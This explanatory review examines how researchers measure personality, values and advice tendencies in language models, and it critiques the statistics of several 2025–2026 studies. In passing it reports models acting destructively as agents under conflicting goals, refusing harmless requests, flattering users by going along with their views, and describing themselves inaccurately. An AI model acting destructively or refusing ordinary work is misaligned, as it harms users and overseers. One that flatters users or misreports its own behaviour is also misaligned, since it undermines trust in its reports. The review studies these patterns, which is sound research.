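The simplest score is the share of scenarios in which a persona picks the option for a given trait. Yost and colleagues also use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate respondents' traits and the properties of test items together. This helps because some choices are more informative than others. If nearly every persona waits for backup in a scenario, that choice reveals little about any one of them.

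They use a nominal response model, which suits options that have no natural order. The probability that a persona picks option k in a given scenario is

P(k) = exp(α_k + a × θ_k) / [exp(α_1 + a × θ_1) + … + exp(α_6 + a × θ_6)]

Here θ_k is the persona's level on the trait that option k represents, with 0 as the average. The intercept α_k is the option's general appeal in that scenario. The discrimination a is how strongly traits affect the choice in that scenario. If a were 0, every persona would have the same probabilities. Dividing by the sum over all six options makes the probabilities add up to 1.

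The following example uses the actions from the store scenario, but all the numbers are invented. It sets a to 1.5 and compares a persona that is average on every trait with one that differs only in having an agreeableness level of +1.

| Trait | Action, shortened | Appeal (α) | Average persona | Agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Secure the perimeter, confirm backup | 1.5 | 48% | 35% |
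| Honesty-humility | Wait outside, as the rules require of everyone | 0.9 | 26% | 19% |
| Agreeableness | Urge the suspect to cooperate peacefully | 0.0 | 11% | 35% |
| Openness | Move the car to light up the entrance | −0.4 | 7% | 5% |
| Extraversion | Approach the entrance and call out | −0.8 | 5% | 3% |
| Emotionality | Radio for more support, keep rechecking | −1.2 | 3% | 2% |

For the agreeable persona, the agreeable option contributes exp(0 + 1.5 × 1) = 4.48 and the other five options together contribute 8.36. The probability of the agreeable option is therefore 4.48/(4.48 + 8.36), or 35%.

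Yost and colleagues fitted the model to answers that Gemma gave to 150 scenarios as each of 250 personas. Gemma answered each scenario five times per persona, and the researchers kept the most common answer. Discrimination was above 1.0 in 76% of the scenarios, so a difference in traits noticeably changes the probabilities in most of them.

### What happens when traits compete

In the invented example, the two personas are equally conscientious, but the agreeable one picks the conscientious option 35% of the time, while the other picks it 48% of the time. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which traits are strongest within one respondent, but they are a poor way to tell which of two respondents has more of a trait.

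Raising all six trait levels by 1 multiplies every term in the formula's numerator and denominator by exp(1.5), which cancels. A persona that is high on everything therefore makes the same choices as an average one, and the choices provide no evidence about the overall level. For that, the estimation relies on its starting assumption that each trait averages zero, so the six estimates for any persona add up to roughly zero and cannot all be high.

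This limit affects one of the paper's case studies. The persona Officer Eleanor Hagedorn scored above average on all six traits in a HEXACO questionnaire, including 2.38 standard deviations above average on conscientiousness, but in the scenarios she picked the conscientious option only 8.3% of the time. Yost and colleagues suggest that scenarios bring out whichever strong traits matter most for a decision. That may be true, but the format would give some of her strong traits low scores anyway, because six shares that add up to 100% can't all be high.

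The same constraint affects the correlations between traits. Among the personas, the conscientiousness score had a correlation of −0.86 with agreeableness and −0.85 with openness, which Yost and colleagues interpret as a rule-bound orientation that trades off against warmth and creativity. Much of this is arithmetic. Every percentage point that conscientiousness gains has to come from the other five shares. The standard deviation of the conscientiousness share is 21 points, and those of the other five add up to 30.4. Conscientiousness must therefore have an average correlation of −21/30.4, or −0.69, with the others, counting each in proportion to its spread. (The published figures are rank correlations, so the comparison is approximate.)

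TRAIT avoids the problem because each of its options is high or low on a single trait, so a choice on an agreeableness question doesn't affect the extraversion score. Making options compete can still reduce answers that merely make the model look good, as in the questionnaire with matched pairs of statements, if the options are equally attractive.

In the police scenarios, Gemma without a persona chose the conscientious option 58% of the time, the honest one 32%, and the other four a combined 10%. Following procedure is usually the correct answer in police work, so these choices may reflect knowledge of the job more than character. There is also very little data on the rarely chosen traits. Personas picked the emotional option 1.9% of the time, or about three times in 150 scenarios.

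### Checks against questionnaires and benchmarks

Yost and colleagues report correlations of 0.25 to 0.35 between scenario scores and the matching HEXACO self-reports, and call this the usual standard for convergent validity. In a larger run, Qwen2.5-7B played 1,504 personas across 500 scenarios, and the correlations ranged from −0.12 for honesty-humility to 0.50 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.35 means that one score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. It is also unclear why agreement with self-reports should count in the test's favour when the test is meant to replace them.

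The team also predicted each scenario score from all six questionnaire scores together, and reports that the six scores explain 86% to 99% of the variation. Figures this high are hard to reconcile with the weak individual correlations. One possible cause is a regression without a constant term, which would count the average level of the scenario scores as explained variation, along with differences between personas.

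The main argument for the scenarios is that they predict scores on EmoBench, a benchmark of emotional intelligence, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Across 500 personas, agreeableness in the scenarios had a rank correlation of 0.70 with EmoBench scores, against 0.51 for agreeableness in the questionnaire. Yost and colleagues say that the scenarios predict better than the questionnaire on nearly all dimensions. An exception is emotionality, where the correlation with EmoBench is 0.56 for the questionnaire and 0.29 for the scenarios.

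Neither benchmark is a convincing criterion for character. A model can fail a TruthfulQA question because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and success on EmoBench may reflect skill at reading emotions rather than a tendency to treat people kindly. If TruthfulQA measured honest character, personas that chose the honest option more often should do better on it, but the correlation between honesty-humility and TruthfulQA scores is −0.44. Yost and colleagues place honesty-humility in a "warm-expressive" group of traits associated with lower truthfulness. A simpler reading is that at least one of the two tests doesn't measure honesty. The correlations also aren't independent findings, because a higher scenario score on one trait comes at the expense of others.

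The persona description is in the prompt for both the scenarios and the benchmarks, so the correlation of 0.70 may show only that a persona has a consistent effect. The same may be true of the match that Serapio-García and colleagues found between questionnaires and social media posts. A more relevant criterion would be the same persona's behaviour in a simulated patrol, where it has to take one action after another.

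Persona scores were very stable across repeated runs, with intraclass correlations from 0.87 to 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). Yet persona accounted for only 3.8% of the variance in single answers, while scenario accounted for 38.9% and 57.3% was unexplained. Both can be true because each score averages hundreds of answers, which makes a small effect on each answer detectable. Yost and colleagues call 3.8% a conservative estimate, since it leaves out cases where a persona acts differently only in certain kinds of scenario.

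The percentages may not mean much, because a variance requires numbers and the six options have no natural order. For the item response model, the researchers coded the options from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order of trait. Treating these codes as quantities and using the published average shares gives a total variance of 2.37, very close to the published 2.40. If the team calculated it this way, a switch from agreeableness to openness counts as five times as large as a switch from agreeableness to conscientiousness, and numbering the traits differently would change the percentages.

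In a further check, the estimated trait levels significantly predicted the choice of the matching option for five of the six traits, all except emotionality. This check is partly circular because the researchers had estimated those levels from the same choices.

All of these results concern characters played by small models. We have so far learned little from the scenarios about how two assistants differ without an assigned role. A persona's answers can also reflect the model's stereotypes about that kind of person. In one analysis with GPT-4.1, personas with Colombian, East Asian, Hispanic or Southeast Asian backgrounds chose the conscientious option about 52% of the time, more than twice the overall average of about 24%. Yost and colleagues flag this as a possible bias.

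### What the options keep from the questionnaire

The police options describe motives as well as actions. In the store scenario, the honest, conscientious and emotional officers all wait for backup and differ mainly in their reasons. The honest officer cares about fairness "even when no one is watching", the conscientious one values thoroughness, and the emotional one worries about making a mistake. A model that picks one of these options is therefore choosing a self-description along with a course of action. Removing the motives and testing whether raters can still match the options to traits would show how much of the score depends on the motives.

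TRAIT's options mostly describe actions, but its scenarios are derived from questionnaire items, so the test still relies on the assumption that human personality traits apply to models. Its questions are also framed as requests for advice. A model that recommends taking a mindfulness class with a friend has given sociable advice, which may not match how outgoing the model itself is in conversation.

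In both tests the model only states a preference, and its choice has no consequences. The fixed list also rules out other responses, as the one-word replies do in the laboratory tasks. An officer could sensibly light up the entrance, call out to the suspect and wait for backup at the same time, but the model has to pick one option. Only a test scored from free text could record the combination.

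## Scenario tests scored from the advice a model gives

People who ask an assistant for advice usually get a few sentences of prose, and researchers can score that prose instead of a choice from a list. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) does this with STAR (Situational Testing of Advisory Recommendations). The team, mostly at Google Research, tested 25 models on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. It also asked people which action was best in each scenario, so every model score can be compared with a human one.

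### From a questionnaire statement to a classified reply

The human questionnaires include the statement "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his ...", which is ambiguous when applied to a model giving advice. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, the model could put itself in the shoes of the friend or the user. The researchers therefore reworded the statement as a recommendation that a person who is upset at someone try to see things from the other person's side.

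Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, rewrote the statements, and the researchers checked every rewrite by hand. They dropped statements that no advice could express, such as "I sweat when anxious" and "I can tell if people are lying".

Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each remaining statement. Each is a short message from a user torn between two actions, one that follows the recommendation and one that goes against it. In an invented example for the statement above, a user's sister has cancelled dinner for the third time, and the user asks whether to find out what is going on in her life or to tell her that the excuses have to stop.

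Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers discarded it if any checker found that the dilemma wasn't real or the actions didn't fit the statement. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers gave them 100 scenarios paired with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

The tested model receives the user's message and is told to reply in at most two sentences, recommending exactly one of the two actions. It might write, "Ask her what has been going on, because three cancellations suggest that something is wrong." An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then reads the message, the reply and both actions, and classifies the reply as recommending one of the actions or neither. Identifying the recommended action is easier than rating how empathetic a reply sounds, so the judge's own biases have less influence on the result. The researchers checked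 100 classifications by hand and agreed with all of them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire statements, without duplicates | 260 |
| Statements that could become advice | 155 |
| Scenarios written (16 per statement) | 2,480 |
| Scenarios that passed the check | 2,262 |
| People choosing the better action, per scenario | 10 |
| Replies per model and scenario | 20 |

The paper has 2,262 scenarios, each with ten human judgements. The figure of "23k scenarios" in its abstract is a mistake, as about 23,000 is the total number of judgements.

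### Three scores

The trait-positive rate is the percentage of answers that favour the action expressing the trait. If 18 of a model's 20 replies recommend the impulsive action, its rate for that scenario is 90%. The human rate is calculated the same way from the ten annotators' answers. Annotators could also answer that the actions were about equally good, which counts as half a vote for each.

The distributional gap is the absolute difference between the model's rate and the human rate. Directional alignment measures only whether the two rates are on the same side of 50%. Taubenfeld and colleagues average directional alignment over the scenarios where at least 80% of the human vote went to one action.

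The first scenario in the table comes from STAR. A user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten annotators preferred to wait. The other two scenarios and all the model's answers are invented.

| Scenario | Human rate | Model rate | Distributional gap | Same side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland trip, impulsive action | 0% | 90% | 90 points | No |
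| Second scenario | 90% | 60% | 30 points | Yes |
| Third scenario | 55% | 95% | 40 points | Not counted |

This model's directional alignment is 50%, one match out of two. The second scenario counts as a match even though 40% of the model's replies recommend what nearly all the annotators rejected. The third doesn't count toward the total because the annotators were too divided.

### Where people agree

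When all ten annotators agreed, the closed models and the open ones with at least 120 billion parameters nearly always leaned the same way as the annotators. When only 80% to 90% of annotators agreed, even the best of these models matched the majority just roughly 80–85% of the time. The paper's main finding, that frontier models miss a human consensus in 15–20% of cases, comes from this second group of scenarios. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse, often little better than chance when the majority was below 90%.

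Taubenfeld and colleagues say that the strongest models "regularly diverge from clear social norms". That claim is too strong when the majority is eight in ten annotators. In those scenarios, a typical annotator also disagrees with the majority 15–20% of the time, so a frontier model agrees with the majority about as often as one person does. Some of these majorities may also be due to chance, because ten random people from an evenly divided public would produce a majority of at least eight about 11% of the time.

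The individual misses are more informative. Grok 4 advised booking the Iceland trip at once. Claude Sonnet 4 advised a manager to tell a team worried about layoffs that the manager shared their fear, while 90% of annotators preferred to hide it. Taubenfeld and colleagues think several models share a bias towards emotional openness at work, but they base this on reading examples and don't say how common it is.

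### Where people are divided

Even when the annotators split evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's 20 replies to a scenario recommended the same action. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto one action. The instruction to commit doesn't fully explain it, since a model could choose one action in half of its replies and the other in the rest.

Comparing these replies with the votes of ten human annotators is misleading, however, because all 20 replies come from one model. A person asked the same question 20 times would probably repeat themselves too. A better comparison uses one reply from each of ten models from different developers or product lines. Their agreement never fell below 83%, while ten coin flips would average about 62% agreement. So the models give more uniform advice than people do, and a user who consults a second assistant will often get the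 same advice.

This uniformity makes it harder for a test to distinguish between models. However, Google's blog post on the study, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), reports that frontier models differ substantially in how often they support a trait when people are divided. Both findings can be true if models agree on most scenarios and differ consistently on the rest.

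*DelegationBench* (2026) found similar stability in a test of when a model should act for a user and when it should ask first. Models made the same decision in all five trials for 81% of the scenarios where human annotators split two to one and 78% of those where they all agreed. Human disagreement about a case doesn't seem to make a model's answer less stable, even when the model is allowed to ask.

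### Careful self-descriptions and impulsive advice

Taubenfeld and colleagues also had each model rate its agreement with the rewritten statements, from 1 to 7. This is a fairer test of self-report than a general personality questionnaire, because the statements concern advice and the scenarios were derived directly from those statements. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios.

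The comparison uses only scenarios where fewer than 70% of annotators agreed. A model that generally recommends seeing the other person's side may rightly advise against it when that person's view is harmful. Its advice then reflects the facts of the case and doesn't show that its self-description was wrong. When people are divided, an obviously correct answer is less likely, so a model's choice is more likely to reflect its own leaning.

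This filter makes sense, but it changes what a rate of 50% means. It leaves only scenarios where people choose the impulsive action between 30% and 70% of the time, and many of those people would probably describe themselves as careful. A model can therefore fall below the midpoint on one scale and above it on the other without being inconsistent.

Rankings avoid this problem, and they are also evidence against self-report. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not express it more in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with advice that followed it, and for several traits the relationship was negative. Across models, the link between self-ratings and advice was even weaker when the team included the scenarios with a clear majority.

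### Scoring the probability of a reply

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* avoids the need for a judge by measuring how likely a model is to produce prewritten replies. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. Researchers usually take the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum and is closer to zero for more likely replies.

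The replies come from *Value Portrait* (2025), a dataset of 104 real questions from chat logs and advice forums, with five candidate replies each. People rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and completed short questionnaires on personality and values. A reply gets the tag "agreeableness", for example, if its similarity ratings correlate with people's agreeableness scores at 0.30 or higher.

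A model's score for a trait c is

score(c) = average over questions s of [average of log P(r | s) over the replies r tagged with c]

Suppose one question has two agreeable replies, with log-probabilities of −80 and −100, and another has one, at −70. The per-question averages are −90 and −70, and their mean, −80, is the model's agreeableness score. If its conscientiousness score is −95, agreeableness ranks higher. The team then compares this ranking of traits with the one from the questionnaire.

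Two Big Five questionnaires of different lengths ranked the five traits similarly within each of eight open models, with an average correlation of 0.77. Rankings based on reply probabilities had average correlations of only 0.26 and 0.11 with the questionnaire rankings. For ten human values, such as security and benevolence, the average correlation was 0.74 between questionnaires and about 0.3 between questionnaires and reply probabilities. Rankings of only five traits are noisy, and the correlation between reply probabilities and the 44-item Big Five questionnaire ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 across models, so the averages are a poor guide to any one model.

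The team also tested whether items for the same trait received similar scores. In the questionnaire, the trait an item belongs to explained 49% of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with 9% expected by chance. For reply probabilities, the trait explained no more of the variation than expected by chance. The two results differ partly because questionnaire items reveal what they measure. When the researchers replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say, and reworded the other items similarly, the questionnaire figure fell to 24%.

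Extra tokens and unusual phrases also lower a reply's probability, though they are unrelated to character. The formula doesn't compare a tagged reply with the other four replies to the same question, so a trait can score low because its replies are long or oddly worded. The team repeated the analysis using the average per token, and reply probabilities still agreed with the questionnaires less than the questionnaires agreed with each other. Averaging corrects for length but not for wording. Subtracting the average score of all five replies from the tagged reply's score would be a better correction.

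The method gives an exact and repeatable number for text that resembles a real answer. However, it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it doesn't show what the model would write on its own. When models wrote ten replies of their own to each question, the most likely of the five prepared replies typically ranked fourth among all fifteen. The prepared replies are therefore plausible, but a model's usual answer could differ from all of them.

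### People and models on the same values test

Low agreement between a questionnaire and a scenario test is hard to interpret without knowing how well the two agree in people. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of test to ten models and to 47 people who passed attention checks. The questionnaire has 40 items covering the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The scenario test, VALACT-15K, has fixed answer options, but its scenarios are real requests for advice from Reddit.

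For each of 3,000 posts, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 both wrote one action for each value. The researchers divided the 20 actions into five questions with four options each, for a total of 15,000 questions. In one post, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old will visit the father's new partner, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options are:

- insisting on being consulted in future;
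- proposing a meeting about the agreement;
- focusing on the child's enjoyment of the day;
- reminding the father of family traditions.

A respondent's score for a value is the share of choices that went to the options representing that value. The correlation between questionnaire and scenario scores was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch a "knowledge-action gap" in both groups. With only ten values in each profile, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and the small difference between them is no evidence that questionnaire answers match scenario choices less closely for models than for people.

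The low correlations may also reflect how good each option is as advice, more than self-knowledge. Most advisers would probably propose the meeting, whatever they value. If the options written for tradition tend to be poor advice, even people who care a lot about tradition will seldom choose them. A fairer test is whether the people who rate tradition highest choose its options more often than other people do, because everyone faces the same options.

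Option quality could also explain why the models look so alike. Their scenario profiles correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, and the average model profile correlated with the average human profile at 0.99. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But each person answered only about 110 scenarios, enough to estimate to within 15 percentage points how often they choose a value. Nearly all the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings. People also changed their answers to about 30% of repeated questions. Some of the human variety is therefore noise, although STAR found greater agreement among models than among people even with one answer per respondent.

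In a second experiment, four models picked the action that best reflected a given value 88.7% of the time. When they were told to be a person who holds that value, their accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance". The drop might instead mean that the models played the part well, since someone devoted to achievement wouldn't choose the achievement option in every family dispute.

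### Advice to others and the model's own conduct

As with TRAIT, a model's advice may not match how it acts. A model that tells a user to book a trip at once might still check the dates carefully when it makes the booking itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues reply that advice is worth measuring because advising people is a large part of what assistants do. STAR's human baseline has the same limit, since annotators said which action was preferable, not which they would take.

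In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-5.5's own choice with its advice on how to split a £97 lottery prize between oneself and a malaria charity. They asked the model 20 times as the person deciding and 20 times as an adviser, and every time it answered that the full £97 should go to the charity. In live chats with people who had to make the decision, it suggested donating about £37 on average when it named an amount, almost the same as human advisers did.

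For this decision, it made no difference whether the model was advising or choosing. Its answers differed greatly between a single question and a conversation, which Maier and colleagues attribute to the model accommodating the user's view. STAR uses single questions and cites other research suggesting that dispositions persist in longer interactions. The donation result is a clear exception to that persistence, but it concerns one model and one decision, and the model's own choice had no consequences.

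A good score on advice is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it acts on a user's behalf. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. In the stress tests it reviews, models that scored well on judgement benchmarks could act destructively when goals conflicted or others pressured them.

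### The instruction to commit

In early trials of STAR, most models often replied that both actions were possible unless the prompt told them to choose. Taubenfeld and colleagues compare this instruction to a user insisting on a clear answer. That is realistic, but a forced choice doesn't distinguish a firm recommendation from a slight preference. A model could recommend the same action 20 times out of 20 and, if allowed, say each time that the choice was close. The blog post's description of the models as overconfident therefore goes beyond the data.

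How much models hedge depends on the options they are offered. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), every model chose the "Balanced" option every time, so the researchers removed it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could flip a coin between two patients, but they expressed indecision far less often than people did. These results are compatible because a compromise is more attractive advice than a coin flip.

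*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and a reframing of the problem to 307 dilemmas with two options. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The 15 models chose one 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had, although the two sets covered different dilemmas. STAR's judge would classify a reply that recommended one of these additions as "neither", and the score would leave it out.

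Forcing a choice can also change how well self-reports appear to predict decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, then choose between actions in dilemmas that set the same values against each other. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" while comparing values, and the researchers dropped those answers, the resulting value rankings matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also hedge in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained.

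This result suggests that STAR's self-report comparison might also look better if it left out statements on which a model has no clear view. However, models can also give uniform advice when they aren't forced to choose. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared replies to 1,280 situations from Reddit and found that at least 91% of the replies from each of three frontier models had a reassuring style, compared with 46% of those from people. This measures style, not the recommended action. Running STAR's scenarios with and without the instruction would show how often each model commits to a choice without being told to, and whether it then gives the same advice.

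### What still comes from self-report

STAR's scenarios, like TRAIT's, come from statements that psychologists wrote for people to rate themselves on. STAR's four traits come from a taxonomy of emotional intelligence, which psychologists also measure with self-report questionnaires. The filter removed 105 of the 260 statements, including those about bodily reactions and abilities. STAR therefore measures only the part of human impulsiveness that can be turned into advice.

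Averaging over scenarios assumes that this part is still a single trait. A model might advise booking a cheap trip at once but taking time over a decision to resign. The researchers could check the assumption by testing whether the models that give the most impulsive advice on half of the statements also do so on the other half.

STAR's trait labels also depend on annotators' judgement that an action fits a statement. That judgement doesn't show that impulsive people prefer the actions labelled impulsive. *Value Portrait* tested labels of this kind in samples from two earlier datasets, using the answers of people whose values had been measured. Only 5% of the items in one dataset and 10% in the other matched their labels. STAR's labels may be much better, since its checkers caught most of the deliberate mismatches. Giving its annotators the original questionnaires, as *ActTraitBench* did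 on a smaller scale, would show whether the labels are right, but the labels would then be judged against people's self-reports.

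## Ratings of transcripts by people and by other models

Psychologists who doubt what people say about themselves often ask someone who knows them. Work by David Funder (1995) and Simine Vazire (2010) suggests that self-ratings and other people's ratings agree most on traits that show in behavior and attract little praise or blame, such as talkativeness. They agree less on openness, because much of it consists of private imagination and curiosity. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) also summarises a review by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones (2010), in which observers' ratings often predicted academic and job performance better than self-ratings did. Several observers predicted better than one, and friends and relatives were more accurate than colleagues.

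A person or a second model rates a chat assistant from some of its text, without the long acquaintance a sister has with her brother, so the rating can only be as good as that text.

### Observers who talk to the model first

Huang and Hadfi had GPT-4o play both the subject and the observers. They created 100 characters, each with a name, an age, a gender and a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. The prompt expressed these levels as adjectives, so a character low on extraversion might be described as "timid, silent, unsociable". Each character had 15 observers, made up of five relatives, five friends and five colleagues.

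For every pair, a language model invented a specific relationship and five everyday situations. The observer opened each conversation, and the two took turns until both indicated it was over. The observer then reread its five dialogues and rated the character from 1 to 5 on 50 statements from a standard Big Five questionnaire, such as "is the life of the party". Huang and Hadfi averaged the scores of all the observers. The character also rated itself on the same statements.

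Sixteen people each read five dialogues and filled in the questionnaire about the character, as a check on both sets of scores. The table gives the rank correlations for GPT-4o.

| Trait | Self-ratings and human ratings | Observer ratings and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
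| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.42 |

With only 16 human ratings, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero. By that standard, both the observers and the self-ratings clearly match people on extraversion and agreeableness. Huang and Hadfi repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and across all three models the observers came closer to the human ranking than the self-ratings did in 12 of 15 cases. This favours the observers, but the result is tentative because the human sample is small.

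The study is more convincing about what the self-ratings measure. They correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 with the trait levels in the prompt, so the characters were largely repeating their instructions. One character, Ethan, was given the lowest possible level of agreeableness and rated himself 1.7, but his observers rated him 3.0 on average. In a conversation with his mentor, he apologises for not being much help and accepts the mentor's suggestion.

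On average, observers rated the characters 0.91 points higher on agreeableness than the characters rated themselves, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Among people who know each other well, the corresponding gap is below 0.27 on every Big Five trait. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training has biased the models' self-descriptions. A simpler explanation seems to be that GPT-4o copies unpleasant adjectives onto a questionnaire but remains polite in conversation. The human ratings of agreeableness support this, since they differed from the self-ratings by an average of 1.19 points and from the observers' ratings by 0.47.

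Adding observers helped until there were five to seven, and after that the scores barely changed. Huang and Hadfi compare this to the wisdom of crowds, but all 15 observers are the same model under different names. Each new observer also adds five dialogues, so the improvement may come from having more text. Giving one observer all the dialogues would show whether it does.

### When the observer's form is a human questionnaire

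This method does not rely on the model's self-description, but it still uses traits and statements designed for humans, and the five-point scale. Because the 16 people used the same form as the observers, some of the agreement between them could reflect a shared belief about which qualities go together, such as that polite people are also well organised.

A transcript also covers only what came up in the conversation, whereas a questionnaire is about the whole person. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*. They used a clinical questionnaire for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with separate forms for the patient and an observer. Five models played students with strong, moderate or weak symptoms in nine-turn conversations. After every three turns, the model filled in the self-report form as the student,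 and three LLM judges rated those three turns.

For students with strong symptoms, the self-rating changed by 0.1 points on a 36-point scale over the conversation, while the observers' rating fell by 4.0. The fall nearly disappeared when fixed prompts repeatedly brought up lectures, group work and homework. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the student may have kept the assigned character throughout. The free conversation may have drifted to subjects where that character had little chance to show.

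On 20 texts, the judges' ratings agreed almost perfectly with those of five psychologists (an intraclass correlation of 0.95), so the judges were using the form correctly. But an observer with no evidence about a statement still has to choose a number, so a low rating can mean either that the trait is absent or that the text contained no evidence about it.

### A questionnaire about what assistants do

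Self-reports might fail only because they ask about human traits. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, tested this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, published in June 2026. He wrote 300 items about behavior that varies between assistants, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging, and agreeing with the user to be pleasant. Of these, 240 are statements rated on a five-point scale, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 are scenarios with four possible replies.

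Contreras gave every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, to 25 models from 17 developers. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. His factor analysis sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five groups and dropped the rest:

- **Responsiveness** covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- **Deference** covers staying within the request and withholding judgement.
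- **Guardedness** covers declining ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness** covers original, confident and opinionated answers.
- **Verbosity** covers unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers.

By the usual internal checks, this is an excellent questionnaire. The same five groups appeared in separate analyses of the first 15 runs and the last 15, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each group. None of the groups correlated reliably with a Big Five trait.

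The scoring key is a reason to doubt those checks. All 29 responsiveness statements are reverse-keyed, so a model's score is 6 minus its average agreement. A model raises its score both by denying that it treats instructions as a starting point and by denying that it defers to the user's approach when it knows a better one, although these denials nearly contradict each other. The deference statements are also all reverse-keyed, and the guardedness and boldness statements are all forward-keyed. A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing would therefore raise alpha on all four scales. Contreras acknowledges that such a habit may inflate the figures, although he reports only small gaps between statements he had written in opposite directions.

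The scenario items add to the doubt, because their results were unrelated to those of the statements even though both are self-reports about the same behavior. For each type of behavior, he compared how the two ranked the 25 models, and the average correlation was −0.07.

### What people and judges saw

To collect samples of the models' behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, four for each factor. One asks for restaurant recommendations in a way that invites an opinion but doesn't require one. Each model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 replies.

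He recruited 151 people to rate 300 of the replies, and they gave 906 ratings, a median of 37 per model. For each reply, they rated their agreement with one statement per factor. The one for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored all 2,500 replies on the same statements, except that no judge scored a model from its own developer. The statements describe the reply and don't come from a human personality test, but the ratings still use an agreement scale, as such tests do.

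The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges mostly agreed on how the models differ, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to these ratings. The average association was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate link on average.

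Guardedness is the most informative case because human raters were most consistent about it. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. However, only four of the 20 requests were meant to bring out caution, and a request for restaurant tips gives a model little reason to hold back. On those four requests, the correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.35, with an interval that includes zero. Contreras treats the result as a hypothesis to test.

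Verbosity is an exception to the general pattern, but its interval is wide (−0.18 to 0.70). People rated the statement that the reply gave more information than the user had asked for, which closely resembles one of the questionnaire items. This is another case where specific questions do better than broad ones. Self-reported verbosity had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12) and was somewhat more strongly related to how often it offered further help (0.35).

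### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation can also come from noisy ratings. If people disagree a lot about how verbose each model is, even a perfect self-report can't correlate strongly with their average. Charles Spearman worked out a correction for this in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Contreras measured the reliability of the self-reports by correlating the first 15 runs with the last 15, which gave 0.994 for verbosity. For the human ratings, he randomly split each model's ratings into two halves and checked how similarly the halves ranked the models. He repeated this 1,000 times and adjusted for half the ratings being less reliable than all of them. The resulting reliability for verbosity was only 0.31.

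In the verbosity row, a perfect link between self-report and behavior would produce a correlation of √(0.994 × 0.31), or about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of this maximum possible with these ratings.

It would be a mistake to report 0.71 as the true correlation, because the correction removes the average effect of noise but increases the uncertainty. Dividing the ends of the interval by the same ceiling gives a range from −0.32 to 1.26, and no correlation can exceed 1.

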